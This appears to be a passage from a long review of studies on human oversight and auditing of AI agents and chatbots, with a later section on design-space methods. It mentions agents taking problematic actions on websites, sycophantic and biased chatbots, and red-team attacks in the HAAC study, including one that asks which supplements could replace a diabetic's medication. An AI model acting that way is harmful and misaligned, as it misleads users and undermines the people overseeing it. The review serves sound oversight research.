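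Showing people the results of their own earlier work may help more. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the rise, since everyone saw the results and so there was no comparison group. No display in the studies of browsing agents showed people how often they had been wrong before.

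### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

Tests that start with a finished trace leave out anything a person might do earlier. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the results afterwards. The displays so far mostly help with reviewing results.

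*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares strategies that apply while the agent is running. The researchers argue that earlier work has mostly studied oversight mechanisms as isolated features, which makes broader strategies hard to compare. They therefore describe each strategy by its delegation structure (how the work and its decisions are divided between person and agent) and its engagement level (how closely the person takes part). They tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites.

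Strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible didn't improve as much. No strategy was best on all the subjective measures.

The distinction matters because the harm that remains depends on both:

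harmful actions left = problematic actions × (1 − share corrected)

Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 tasks and people correct half of them, which leaves 20. If agreeing on a plan beforehand halves the number of problematic actions and people still correct half, only 10 remain. Without the plan, people would have to correct 30 of the 40, or 75%, to get the same result. Since the linked checklist did little to help people catch errors, a designer might reasonably work on prevention first.

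Prevention has limits, though, because a plan can't anticipate everything an agent will find on a website. The aquarium agent's assumption about residency, for example, arose from a box on the page. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended both on the controls people had and on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement.

The layout of a live display can make such moments harder to spot. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on pages with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent. But the screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other, so people had to divide their attention. Some said their focus had narrowed. This split screen is common for such agents, so layout is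 a dimension that designers have mostly not varied.

### Three months of oversight

Participants in these experiments worked for about an hour, knew that someone was watching, and had no other work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) instead followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 university students with statistics exercises. Each week, besides teaching and marking, every tutor had to review at least five conversations and comment on the chatbot's behaviour.

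The workload was tolerable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and increasingly doubted that it was worth the effort. One eventually didn't want to read any more. They also couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. A one-hour lab study would probably not reveal either problem. A display that helps people find errors when they read carefully may not help in week ten, when they have started to skim. Attention can fade much sooner. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined during a single task.

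The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for the chatbot's behaviour. One tutor criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another, then noticed the contradiction. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance which answers are wrong. Outside the laboratory, overseers often haven't settled what counts as a mistake, and hit rates then mean little. In the first study of Magentic-UI, one person asked for all of a website's tuna appetizers, noticed that the agent had missed one of six, and decided that five was good enough.

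After two months, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the tutors' interface. The most popular were a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the chatbot's instructions once. The tutors valued this but still couldn't tell whether any particular comment had mattered. The researchers conclude that interface design can make the work more varied and sociable, but can't provide a missing standard or give overseers influence they lack.

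The study provides only limited evidence about displays. It had no comparison group, and its eight participants used the new interface for only about three weeks. A chatbot's conversations are also simpler to review than an agent's actions. The researchers asked about the experience of oversight but didn't count how many of the chatbot's mistakes the tutors caught, so there is still no long-term measurement of error-catching to compare with the laboratory results.

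### Which choices made a difference

The best-supported result is that reorganising a trace makes it faster to search, which two teams found with different agents and displays. Agreeing on a plan leaves people fewer bad actions to catch. Visible failures get people's attention, though perhaps only briefly. The evidence that outcome-oriented displays work better than process-oriented ones is weaker. It comes from six tasks with wrong answers, each display was tested on different tasks, and people caught no more errors with the linked checklist that followed than with the plain trace.

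Each study also covered very little of its design space. The aquarium grid from the first section has twelve cells, and adding two yes-or-no choices, whether to display warnings and whether the person approves a plan first, gives 48 possible designs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs in their second study and two in their third, and Chen and colleagues tested four strategies. The AgentGUI and VibeTrace studies tested two designs each.

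The designs also differed in several ways. Participants highly praised the checklist for showing the agent's assumptions, which the flowchart left out. They may therefore have done better with the checklist because it listed the assumptions rather than because it was organised around the outcome. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding assumptions to a flowchart. Testing that design on the same tasks as the original flowchart and the checklist would help separate the two explanations.

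## Which parts of an auditing tool help people find a model's faults?

Testing the checklist with and without its list of assumptions would be an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the difference. A few studies of auditing tools have included at least partial ablations.

Auditing is harder to score than checking an agent's answer. Researchers know in advance whether an answer, such as the price of an aquarium pass, is right, but nobody has listed the faults that an auditor searches for in a model's outputs. Researchers therefore tend to count something easier, such as how many things the auditor looked at or how many problems they reported.

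### A tree, a list of suggestions, or both

The most complete ablation is in *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for auditing AI systems that turn text into images. If an auditor requests "a cinematic photo of a doctor" and gets 15 images, the tool summarises them in a scene graph, a tree of the things in the pictures. A "foreground" branch might lead to "doctor" and "nurse", and a "background" branch to "office". For the first version of the graph, a language model describes four of the images, and the software merges the descriptions and keeps at most five of the outermost items.

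The auditor can then attach a criterion, such as the doctor's gender, to any item. Another language model labels every image, and a small bar chart of the results appears on the tree. If all 15 doctors are men, the chart makes this obvious. Pointing at a bar highlights the matching images.

Vipera's other main part is a set of suggestions from a language model. The model picks out two images that differ and proposes a criterion based on the difference, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. It also proposes new prompts, such as one that replaces "doctor" with "nurse". If the auditor accepts, Vipera copies the existing criteria to the new prompt so that the two professions are easy to compare.

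With two parts to include or leave out, there are four versions of the tool:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the tree** | A | C |
| **With the tree** | B | D |

Twenty students and four expert auditors looked for problems in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, with 15 minutes for each version of the auditing tool they used. Everyone started with version A and ended with version D. In between, half used B and the other half used C.

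People used more criteria with any of the guided versions than with version A, and the most with version D. They also tried more prompts and generated more images, but mainly when they had suggestions. The tree alone made no noticeable difference to the number of prompts or images. Much of this extra exploration came from the language model, which wrote 87% of the criteria and 62% of the prompts that people used in version C, and 78% and 51% in version D.

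Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was and how well people think they did. Suggestions alone reduced mental demand compared with version A (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). The tree alone did not reduce it, and the median was slightly higher than with version A. One participant said the tree made him realise he could break an image into elements, but two others felt pressured by it.

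People rated their own performance higher with both parts than with neither (corrected p = 0.04). This result is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. With ordinary two-sided tests, the corrected p-values would be about 0.08 for performance and about 0.004 for the drop in mental demand.

### Did the parts help more together?

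The Vipera researchers call the tree and the suggestions "highly complementary". If that means the parts help more together than their separate effects would predict, there is a simple way to check. Take any measure of success and calculate

(D − C) − (B − A)

The interaction between the tree and the suggestions is the tree's effect for people who have suggestions, minus its effect for people who don't. Suppose auditors found 4 faults with neither part (version A), 5 with only the tree (B) and 6 with only suggestions (C). If the effects add up, auditors with both (D) should find 7. If they found 9, each part would be increasing the other's effect, and if they found 6, the tree would be redundant for people who had suggestions.

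The paper doesn't report this calculation, but it gives the figures needed to do it for one measure, bookmarks. Participants bookmarked images and charts they wanted to use in their reports, and the researchers treat bookmarks as a rough count of insights. Versions A to D averaged 1.2, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 bookmarks per prompt. The result is (0.8 − 0.9) − (1.2 − 1.2) = −0.1, so there is no sign that the parts help each other. People bookmarked less per prompt when they had suggestions.

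The order of the versions may explain some of this. Everyone started with A and finished with D, and they audited the same model from the same starting prompt each time. By the third session they had probably noticed the easy problems, and they may also have been tired. The researchers fixed the order because they worried that people who had already used the full tool would rate the simpler versions lower for their missing features. That is a reasonable concern about ratings, but with a fixed order, the effect of combining the parts can't be separated from the effect of going last.

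### More criteria, more faults?

Checking more criteria gives people more opportunities to find a fault, but for some criteria there is no fault to find. In the researchers' example, the suggested criterion reveals that some doctors aren't wearing stethoscopes, which is also true of many real doctors.

Checking more criteria also produces more false alarms. Suppose each image from a generator is equally likely to have either of two values for some attribute. Among 15 images, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 will occur about 3.5% of the time. An auditor who checks five independent criteria like this has a 16% chance of seeing at least one such split, and with 20 criteria the chance rises to 51%. The auditor could generate another 15 images to see whether the pattern returns, but that takes time they could spend on the next suggestion.

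The charts can also be wrong, since a language model does the labelling. Many participants noticed labelling errors, but only about half of those who did tried to correct them, and many trusted the incorrect results. An increase in criteria therefore shows that an audit was broader, but someone independent would have to confirm the faults to show that it was better.

### Three AI assistants at once

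In a larger study, the auditors counted the faults themselves. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called HAAC (Human-Agent Audit Collaboration) on 71 students, most of them new to auditing, who used it to audit a chatbot that recommends products. An attack is a message meant to provoke a fault, such as a question about which supplements could replace a diabetic mother's medication.

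HAAC gives the auditor three AI agents. The first suggests attacks, the second reads the finished conversation and flags possible faults, and the third drafts a report. Each student had 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half started with the agents, so practice can't easily explain the difference between the two sessions.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
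| **Attacks sent** | 248 | 310 |
| **Attacks judged successful** | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| **Average success rate per student** | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| **Attack strategies tried per student** | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| **Types of fault covered per student** | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Responses rated high or critical in severity** | 14% | 43% |

Students' average success rate more than tripled with the agents, a statistically significant increase. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 had no successes with or without the agents. Students also tried a wider range of strategies, but the small increase in the number of fault types they covered wasn't significant after correction.

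The study's weak point is that the students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted half they could consult the second agent's verdict. The agents may have helped them find more real faults (better sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or may have made them more willing to call a response a fault (a lower criterion).

There are signs of the latter. The second agent flagged 275 of the 310 responses, but students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so at least 224 of the flags didn't correspond to a success. Even so, students recorded the same fault category as the agent for 264 of the 275. One student complained that the agent "wanted to over report", though another said it caught several safety failures they would have missed.

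The attacks that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted half, where 17 of 132 (12.9%) worked, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted half. Park and colleagues suggest that students learned from the first agent's examples, and several students said so. But the flags could also have produced this difference by lowering the students' standards. The researchers propose a good test, in which experts would judge the conversations without knowing which half each came from.

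Students submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports without edits. With the agents, the median report grew from 16 words to 52, but one student admitted that with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Twenty-four students said that the suggested attacks gave them ideas they might not have had, but six said that the suggestions had anchored their thinking.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems. One wanted to replay a successful attack after the developers had fixed the model. Replaying it before the fix would be useful too, because a fault that recurs is less likely to be the result of chance or an overly generous verdict.

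### What removing a part can show

Each of HAAC's three agents can be present or absent, which makes 2³ = 8 versions. Park and colleagues tested two, one with no agents and one with all three, so their results apply to the three agents together. The students' comments and the records of what they accepted give only some idea of what each agent contributed.

The usual next step would be to take the full tool and remove one agent at a time, which adds three versions. This can mislead when parts overlap. Suppose that a flag and a draft report would each be enough to draw a student's attention to a fault:

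| Version | Faults found |
|---|---|
| All three agents | 10 |
| Without the flags | 10 |
| Without the draft reports | 10 |
| Without either | 4 |

Removing one part at a time would make both seem useless, but dropping both would mean finding six fewer faults. Only the last row shows that the two parts overlap. Vipera had two parts, so its four versions cover every combination, which is the main strength of its design.

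Testing all eight versions of HAAC would still be a small test of composition, because it would only compare the presence and absence of three particular parts, in one layout, for one task. Parts can also be designed differently. The second agent could show evidence without giving a verdict, and Vipera's tree could be a table. An ablation can show whether a part that has already been built is worth keeping, but not whether a different part would work better. It also can't show that a part would be equally useful in another tool, which designers would need to know to predict how a new combination would perform from tests of its pieces.

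Some researchers use easier methods, such as asking users to rate each feature or counting how often they use it. *XAgen* (2025) describes a tool for finding failures in teams of AI agents. Its users rated the visual display of the logs highest of its three features and the feature for giving feedback lowest. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports how often 16 people used each feature of a tool called Pista, and 15 of them used the one for exploring alternative branches. Neither method measures what a feature achieves. Pista's users found it significantly more helpful than the baseline tool and spotted slightly more issues per session (2.12 compared with 1.75), but their success rate was 53%, compared with 50% for the baseline.

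### One image model or four

In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler addition of showing other models' outputs next to the first model's. Fifteen people each typed a prompt and looked at eight images from one model, then saw the same eight beside 24 more from three other models.

One participant asked for images of an intern working in Pittsburgh. With one model, she noticed only that the workers were all outdoors, but with four models she saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned workers wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks. Other participants realised that the tables in images of "a fancy dinner party" were all long and rectangular, in the Western style. Four people said they had stopped inspecting individual images and started looking at the overall pattern.

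A single image can't reveal faults like these. But the second view showed four times as many images as the first and gave people a second look, so thirty-two images from the same model might have revealed just as much. A comparison group that saw those would separate the effect of more images from the effect of more models. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues call their study a pilot and leave controlled experiments to future work.

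A side-by-side display also has a small drawback. Someone who notices a bias while looking at four models still has to go back and check which of them have it.

### Showing people how a chatbot has classified them

The tools described so far in this section work from a model's outputs, but TalkTuner shows information from inside the model and is meant for people with no training in auditing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. A panel beside the chat shows the current reading for each attribute, with a confidence percentage. Users can also pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and have the chatbot answer again.

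Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used three versions of a chat: an ordinary one, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

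A panel that shows how a chatbot has classified its user can be accurate even when the classification is wrong. One man never mentioned his gender, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The chatbot was also recommending dresses, so the panel had faithfully displayed the error that matters to an auditor.

Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour, often by changing a setting and comparing the answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status towards low. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Chen and colleagues hadn't anticipated some of these biases, which is a good argument for giving such tools to a range of people.

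The controls probably led to many of these discoveries, because a display alone can't show how the chatbot would have answered someone else. But this can't be confirmed from the study. It had the three versions needed for an ablation, but participants filled in questionnaires only after the first and third, and the researchers didn't report how many biases people found with each. It's also unclear how often real users would encounter the same biases. Pinning an attribute pushes the activations further than an ordinary conversation might, so setting income to "low" could produce a more stereotyped answer than a person on a low income would actually get.

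People liked the panel, rating their desire to see the chatbot's readings at 6.11 on a seven-point scale and to use the controls at 6.00. Some also found it uncomfortable, especially when the readings were wrong.

### Predicting a chatbot's traits

Many people now write instructions for their own chatbots, and a request to be supportive can produce one that agrees with everything. Neural Transparency is meant to warn them. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, found a direction b for each trait by taking a model's average activations when it acts out the trait and subtracting its average when it acts out the opposite. The score for a new set of instructions is

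s = (a · b) / |b|

where a is the activation at the last token of the instructions and |b| is the length of b. A circular chart shows the scores as wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support and predicted its traits. Then 42 saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of definitions. The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

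Everyone made these predictions before the chart appeared, so they are evidence that people could use help, but not that the chart provides it. The chart showed no benefit on the measures that could have detected one. People with the chart revised their instructions about as often as people without it (an average of 1.64 versions, compared with 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

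The group with the chart still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. They also trusted their chatbots more than the other group did (5.60 compared with 5.13). Their chatbots were no better, so it would be worrying if the chart had caused this extra trust, but the evidence that it did is thin. The change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups, and the group with the chart may have started out a little more trusting.

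Some of the 11 misjudgements may also come from errors in the chart's scores. Karny and colleagues checked the scores against instructions that asked for a trait at five strengths. The requested strength explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy, but only 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. People may therefore have been right when their prediction of a chatbot's truthfulness differed from the chart's score.

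### When the display is also the answer key

In a follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the same team randomly assigned 246 people to no chart, a fixed chart, or a chart that updated during the conversation. The updating version also had cues marking the biggest shift and a panel showing how each trait had changed. People chatted for ten minutes, then rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers measured the typical gap between these ratings and the average activation scores.

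People with either chart came closer to the scores than people with none (d = −0.36), and people with the updating chart came closer than people with the fixed one (d = −0.32), though both effects are fairly small. Only people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot. Both charts occupy the same cell in the grid that Huang and colleagues drew up for model internals, so a design choice outside the grid made a measurable difference. The experiment tested the updates, the panel and the cues only together, as a single design, so it can't show which of them helped.

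People were graded against the same scores that the charts displayed. Suppose the chart shows empathy at −0.4, but independent readers of the conversation would rate it +0.6. Someone who copies the chart has an error of 0, while someone who reads the replies carefully and answers +0.6 has an error of 1. Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't just copy an answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart kept changing. This makes copying harder, but someone who roughly averaged the displayed scores would still do well.

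One participant ignored the updating chart, saying the replies were enough to tell whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. This participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The activation score for empathy was negative on every turn, and the researchers count the rating as the largest possible miss, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The chart was more accurate than the participant if the activations reveal a coldness that will show up later, and less accurate if they don't. Researchers could help settle this by asking independent readers to rate the replies and checking whether low activation scores predict unkind behaviour later in the conversation.

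## Has systematic exploration beaten intuition in other kinds of design?

Studies of oversight tools mostly compare finished designs. Testing whether one design method works better than another requires experiments in which people or programs design the same thing by different methods. Researchers have done this for web advertisements, toy launchers and control panels. On the whole, the results favour looking at several options before settling on one. They give much less support to the full procedure of listing dimensions and crossing their values.

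### Three drafts before any feedback

In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues asked 33 people to design a banner advertisement for a student-run design magazine. Each person made five drafts, with ten minutes for each, and then a final version. Seventeen people worked in series, reading comments on each draft before starting the next. The other sixteen worked in parallel, making three drafts before reading comments on any of them, then two more before reading comments on those.

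To guide the search, an experimenter picked three comments for each draft from a list of about 50 that professionals had written. Both groups got the same number of comments. The researchers then ran all 33 final ads on the social network MySpace for 15 days, and four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals rated them. The last two columns below regroup the participants by whether they had any experience in ad or graphic design.

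| | Parallel | Series | Some experience | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clicks per million showings** | 445 | 398 | 465 | 353 |
| **Expert rating (out of 50)** | 24.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 | 21.0 |
| **Seconds spent on the magazine's site** | 31.3 | 12.9 | 38.0 | 7.6 |
| **Similarity of one person's drafts** | 2.78 | 3.25 | 3.15 | 2.88 |

The parallel group did better on every measure of performance, but the evidence is fairly weak. The p-values for clicks over the whole campaign, expert ratings and the designers' gain in confidence are all about 0.05, and the difference in time on the site is significant only on a one-sided test. The agreement between the measures adds some support, though they all come from the same 33 people.

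Experience was associated with a bigger improvement than method, with 112 extra clicks per million compared with 47 for working in parallel. None of the participants was a professional designer, so even the experienced ones had fairly modest experience. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, and experienced people may have differed in other ways. Still, their drafts were more alike than the novices', so they got better results from a narrower search. Dow and colleagues suggest that experts may know in advance which areas are promising, which is a fair description of good intuition.

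Working in parallel may have helped because people who got immediate feedback kept polishing their first idea instead of finding a better one. One of them said, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea." But the variety of a person's drafts didn't predict clicks or ratings, so breadth probably isn't the whole explanation. Seeing comments on three drafts side by side may also have made the general principles easier to grasp. Morale may have mattered too, since eight of the 17 people who worked in series described the feedback as negative and none of the parallel group did. If comparison and morale explain most of the benefit, a team could get it without a grid, by sketching three displays before showing any of them to a critic.

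A later experiment with physical objects had a similar result. In *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (Murphy, Floresca and colleagues, 2022), 46 first-year engineering students each designed a device that uses rubber bands to launch a foam ball at a target ten feet away. Each student submitted two designs for 3D printing and then a final one. Half tested their first device before designing the second, while the other half designed both before testing either. Students got no expert advice on quality, so they relied on their own test launches to guide their designs.

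The task was hard, and only nine of the 23 students who worked in parallel scored any points in the final competition, compared with three of the other 23. Murphy and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044, but an exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives about 0.09. Confidence rose significantly only in the parallel group, but the two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly at the end. Overall, students seemed largely unaware that working in parallel had any advantages.

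*Building Fast to Think Faster* describes a related comparison in which some engineering students had to build several first prototypes in the time others had for one. The students assigned several prototypes felt more rushed and less satisfied at first, but their designs performed better. Murphy and colleagues point out that many of these students didn't build several as instructed, so the better designers may have been the ones who built more.

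These experiments support trying a few ideas before committing to one. None of the participants had to list dimensions or combine options across them, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a full design space would have helped further.

### Searching 10¹⁷ interfaces

*Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2010) describes SUPPLE, a program that searches a whole space of interface designs. It starts from a list of what an interface must let people do, with no instructions about how it should look. For a classroom, the list includes switching each light on and off, setting its level from 0 to 10, and choosing what the projector shows. SUPPLE picks a control for each item, such as a slider or a list for the light level, and arranges the controls in panels, tabs or windows. Designers can add rules, such as requiring the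 controls for all the lights to look the same or preventing a checkbox from being the only thing in a tab.

Every candidate has a cost, and the program looks for the lowest. In a simplified version, the costs of the controls add up:

total cost = power switch + light level + projector input

Suppose the program has already found a complete interface with a score of 7, where lower is better. It then tries a menu for the power switch, which adds 3, and a list for the light level, which adds 5. The total is already 8 without the projector, so the program can discard every interface that begins with these two choices. This method, called branch and bound, still finds the lowest score because every interface it skips scores worse than one it has already found.

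The largest spaces in the tests had about 10¹⁷ interfaces. Checking them all at a billion a second would take more than three years. With a cost function that makes the calculation easy, SUPPLE found the best interface in under a second in most cases and in a little over a minute in the worst.

The score can reflect a user's preferences or, more interestingly for people with motor impairments, how hard the interface is for a particular person to operate. In *Automatically generating user interfaces adapted to users' motor and vision capabilities*, Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld tested how each user moves a pointer, built a model of the person's abilities from that single test, and had a program minimise the predicted difficulty. In a preliminary study, one user completed tasks that she couldn't perform with a standard interface. The others saved 20% of their time on average, though results ranged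 from a 3% slowdown to a 43% speedup.

The fuller study compared SUPPLE's interfaces with manufacturers' default interfaces. SUPPLE improved speed and accuracy for people with and without impairments, and people with impairments were also significantly more satisfied. This is better evidence for systematic search than the ad experiment, because SUPPLE actually searched a large space using an explicit score.

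However, the comparison was fairly easy to win, because a manufacturer designs its default for a typical user with typical hands. A skilled designer who spent a day watching one person struggle with a mouse might do as well as SUPPLE, but nobody tested that. Gajos and colleagues don't intend the program to replace designers. They argue that no company can design by hand for everyone, and that one improved default wouldn't be enough because people with different impairments benefited from very different interfaces.

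SUPPLE also depends on people to invent the controls it chooses from, such as sliders and lists.

Draco, a program that recommends charts, does something similar with knowledge about chart design. Its developers wrote this knowledge as constraints. A chart that breaks a hard constraint is out. Other constraints have weights, and a chart that breaks them pays a penalty:

cost = w₁ × n₁ + w₂ × n₂ + …

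Here n is the number of times the chart breaks a constraint and w is that constraint's weight. Suppose an unnecessary colour has a weight of 1 and a crowded axis has a weight of 4. A chart with three unnecessary colours gets a total penalty of 3, so it ranks above a chart whose only fault is a crowded axis. A weighted sum can balance several small faults against a large one, while a fixed ranking of channels, like Mackinlay's, leaves less room to do so.

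Researchers can fit Draco's weights to experiments on how well people read different charts, so new evidence can improve the ranking without anyone rewriting all the rules. Agreement with those experiments tests the score, but learning whether the search beats intuition would require comparing charts by analysts who use Draco with charts by analysts who rely on their own trained judgment.

### Naming the dimensions is hard

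In SUPPLE and Draco, programmers define the space once and a computer searches it. In morphological analysis, people have to define a new space for each problem, which seems difficult even for experts. When researchers tried a web-based system for laying out their own fields as design spaces, they found it hard to start from dimensions. After two studies with five people each, the system's makers built a prototype that started from examples instead and tried it with eleven people. They found that researchers varied a lot in their ability to name the dimensions of their own fields, and that many would need considerable help.

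These studies were very small, and they measured whether people could build a design space, not whether the space led to better work. The participants were also describing fields they already knew, while a team designing oversight for a new kind of agent has less knowledge to draw on.

Questions, Options and Criteria requires less, since a team can add a question whenever one comes up. But recording an idea still interrupts the work, because the designer must decide whether it is an option, a criterion or a new question, then find its place in the diagram, and may lose their train of thought. The designer has to do this work immediately, while the benefit often goes to whoever inherits the design a year later. People probably wouldn't keep such diagrams up for long unless they were required to.

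Human-computer interaction has plenty of design spaces all the same. Fang, Yatani and Hornbæk (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI*, reviewed 615 papers in which the word "framework" was prominent, from ten years of CHI, a leading conference in the field. Some of the frameworks are design spaces. The papers divide as follows:

| What the paper mainly does | Papers | Share |
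|---|---|---|
| Creates a framework | 336 | 54.6% |
| Uses one | 152 | 24.7% |
| Mentions one | 55 | 8.9% |
| Adapts one | 44 | 7.2% |
| Tests one | 24 | 3.9% |
| Reviews how people have used one | 4 | 0.7% |

For every paper that mainly tests a framework, about sixteen create or adapt one. In eleven of the 24 tests, at least one of the testers had helped to create the framework. The ratio slightly overstates the imbalance, because each paper has only one label, and a paper that both proposes and tests a framework counts as creating one. But Fang and colleagues also read the new frameworks closely and found that many had no formal validation. Only two papers had a section on how to use the framework.

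Researchers often test a framework by sorting existing work into it, as Card and his colleagues did with earlier input devices. This shows that the dimensions describe what people have already built, but not that they help anyone think of something better. Fang and colleagues found no distinct method for testing whether they do. Papers usually just applied the framework and presented the result. The field has therefore been producing design spaces at a growing rate without finding out whether they improve design. Their popularity is poor evidence that they work, though the lack of testing doesn't show that they fail.

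### Is design a search at all?

A more basic objection is that a design space misdescribes what designers do. *Human-computer interaction as science* (Reeves, 2015) traces the idea of a scientific design space to research on the computer mouse at Xerox PARC. Stuart Card, who later helped map the space of input devices, was unhappy with experiments that compared one mouse with another, because they showed which was better but not why. He turned to psychology for a theory that could predict good designs. Reeves connects this approach to Herbert Simon, who treated design as a search through possible solutions for a satisfactory one.

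Reeves argues that this view settles too much in advance. Once someone has described a design problem as a set of dimensions with a score, the description itself makes it look like a problem for experiments and optimisation. The analyst also derives the dimensions from existing designs, and designers then have to work within those dimensions. Dow and colleagues, who are much friendlier to experiments, acknowledge part of this when they write that problems and solutions evolve together and that constraints are often negotiable.

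The chatbot tutors in the three-month study, for example, had no agreed standard for how the chatbot should behave. A team that tried every combination of layout and filter would have missed the need to design one, because such a standard isn't part of the interface.

Reeves doesn't compare products that came from design spaces with products that didn't, so the argument isn't evidence that design spaces give worse results. It is more useful as a warning about when to use them. SUPPLE's designers could define the problem in advance because a classroom's lights and projector do the same things however the panel looks. A team that doesn't yet know what reviewers need to see would do better to find out before laying out a design space.

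### The case for building what you need

Building something is often the quickest way to find out. An auditor whose model has started answering English questions in Russian needs to know the reason within the week. A tool that helps the auditor find it is good enough, even if a better one was possible.

Building things also reveals choices that nobody would have listed. Neuronpedia built its dashboard for positive and negative activations because of trouble with one unusual model. The CoinRun team turned to patches of real game frames only after generated pictures had failed, and the grammar they had borrowed didn't include that option. The two teams probably wouldn't have reached these designs by studying a table of dimensions.

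Grammars also need examples. Wilkinson's grammar and the 2018 grammar for neural networks both grew out of working software. This fits with the difficulty researchers had when they tried to start from dimensions. People probably need to see several designs before they can say how those designs differ.

A tool built by intuition never has to outperform an alternative. Its builder sees that it works and moves on, without trying similar designs that might have worked twice as well. Reeves cites a complaint by Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton that their field produces too many one-off "existence proofs", which show that a design is possible without exploring others like it.

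Olah and colleagues had sensible reasons for grouping neurons with NMF in the Labrador interfaces and for using generated pictures instead of real photographs, but it took a comparison to tell which choice was right. When other researchers tested these choices on people, NMF beat PCA, but photographs beat generated pictures, at least for the task they tested.

In both comparisons, someone noticed that a single choice had alternatives and tested them, without needing a grid of hundreds of cells. This takes much less work than full enumeration and addresses much of the complaint against ad hoc tools. It can't find combinations that work well even though their parts look unpromising alone, but it is not yet clear how common those are.

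### A search is only as good as its score

The successful searches had a quick way to tell good designs from bad ones. The students could launch a ball and see where it landed. SUPPLE could test a user's movements once and then predict how hard an interface would be for them to operate. The MySpace campaign cost less than $200 for 33 ads and measured what real people did when they saw the ads.

A poor measure can hide the advantage of a better method. Dow's group had earlier compared parallel and serial design of containers that protect a dropped egg, and found no difference in performance. Murphy and colleagues attributed this to the test, because a piece of loose tape could decide whether the egg survived.

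A measure can also be easy to collect and precise but measure the wrong thing. The ad with the fourth-highest click rate ranked 32nd out of 33 in the expert ratings, and it didn't mention the magazine at all. Across all the ads, ratings explained only about 6% of the variation in clicks. It isn't obvious whether clicks or expert ratings are the better guide to which ads would win the magazine readers.

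Feedback during the search has the same problem. In a follow-up, Dow and colleagues gave 30 people comments on their ads that an experimenter had chosen, comments that a computer had picked at random, or no comments. Each group's ads were shown about 49,500 times and got 203, 157 and 179 clicks respectively. Chosen comments clearly beat random ones, but the group with no comments didn't differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that bad feedback helps, though it doesn't show that it is worse than none.

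Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the quality of possible designs follows a bell curve, and a team builds n of them and keeps the one with the best score. On average, its quality will exceed that of a typical design by

gain = r × mₙ

where r is the correlation between the score and true quality, and mₙ is how far the best of n designs typically lies above the average. The gain is in standard deviations, which measure how much designs usually differ.

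| Designs compared | Perfect score (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
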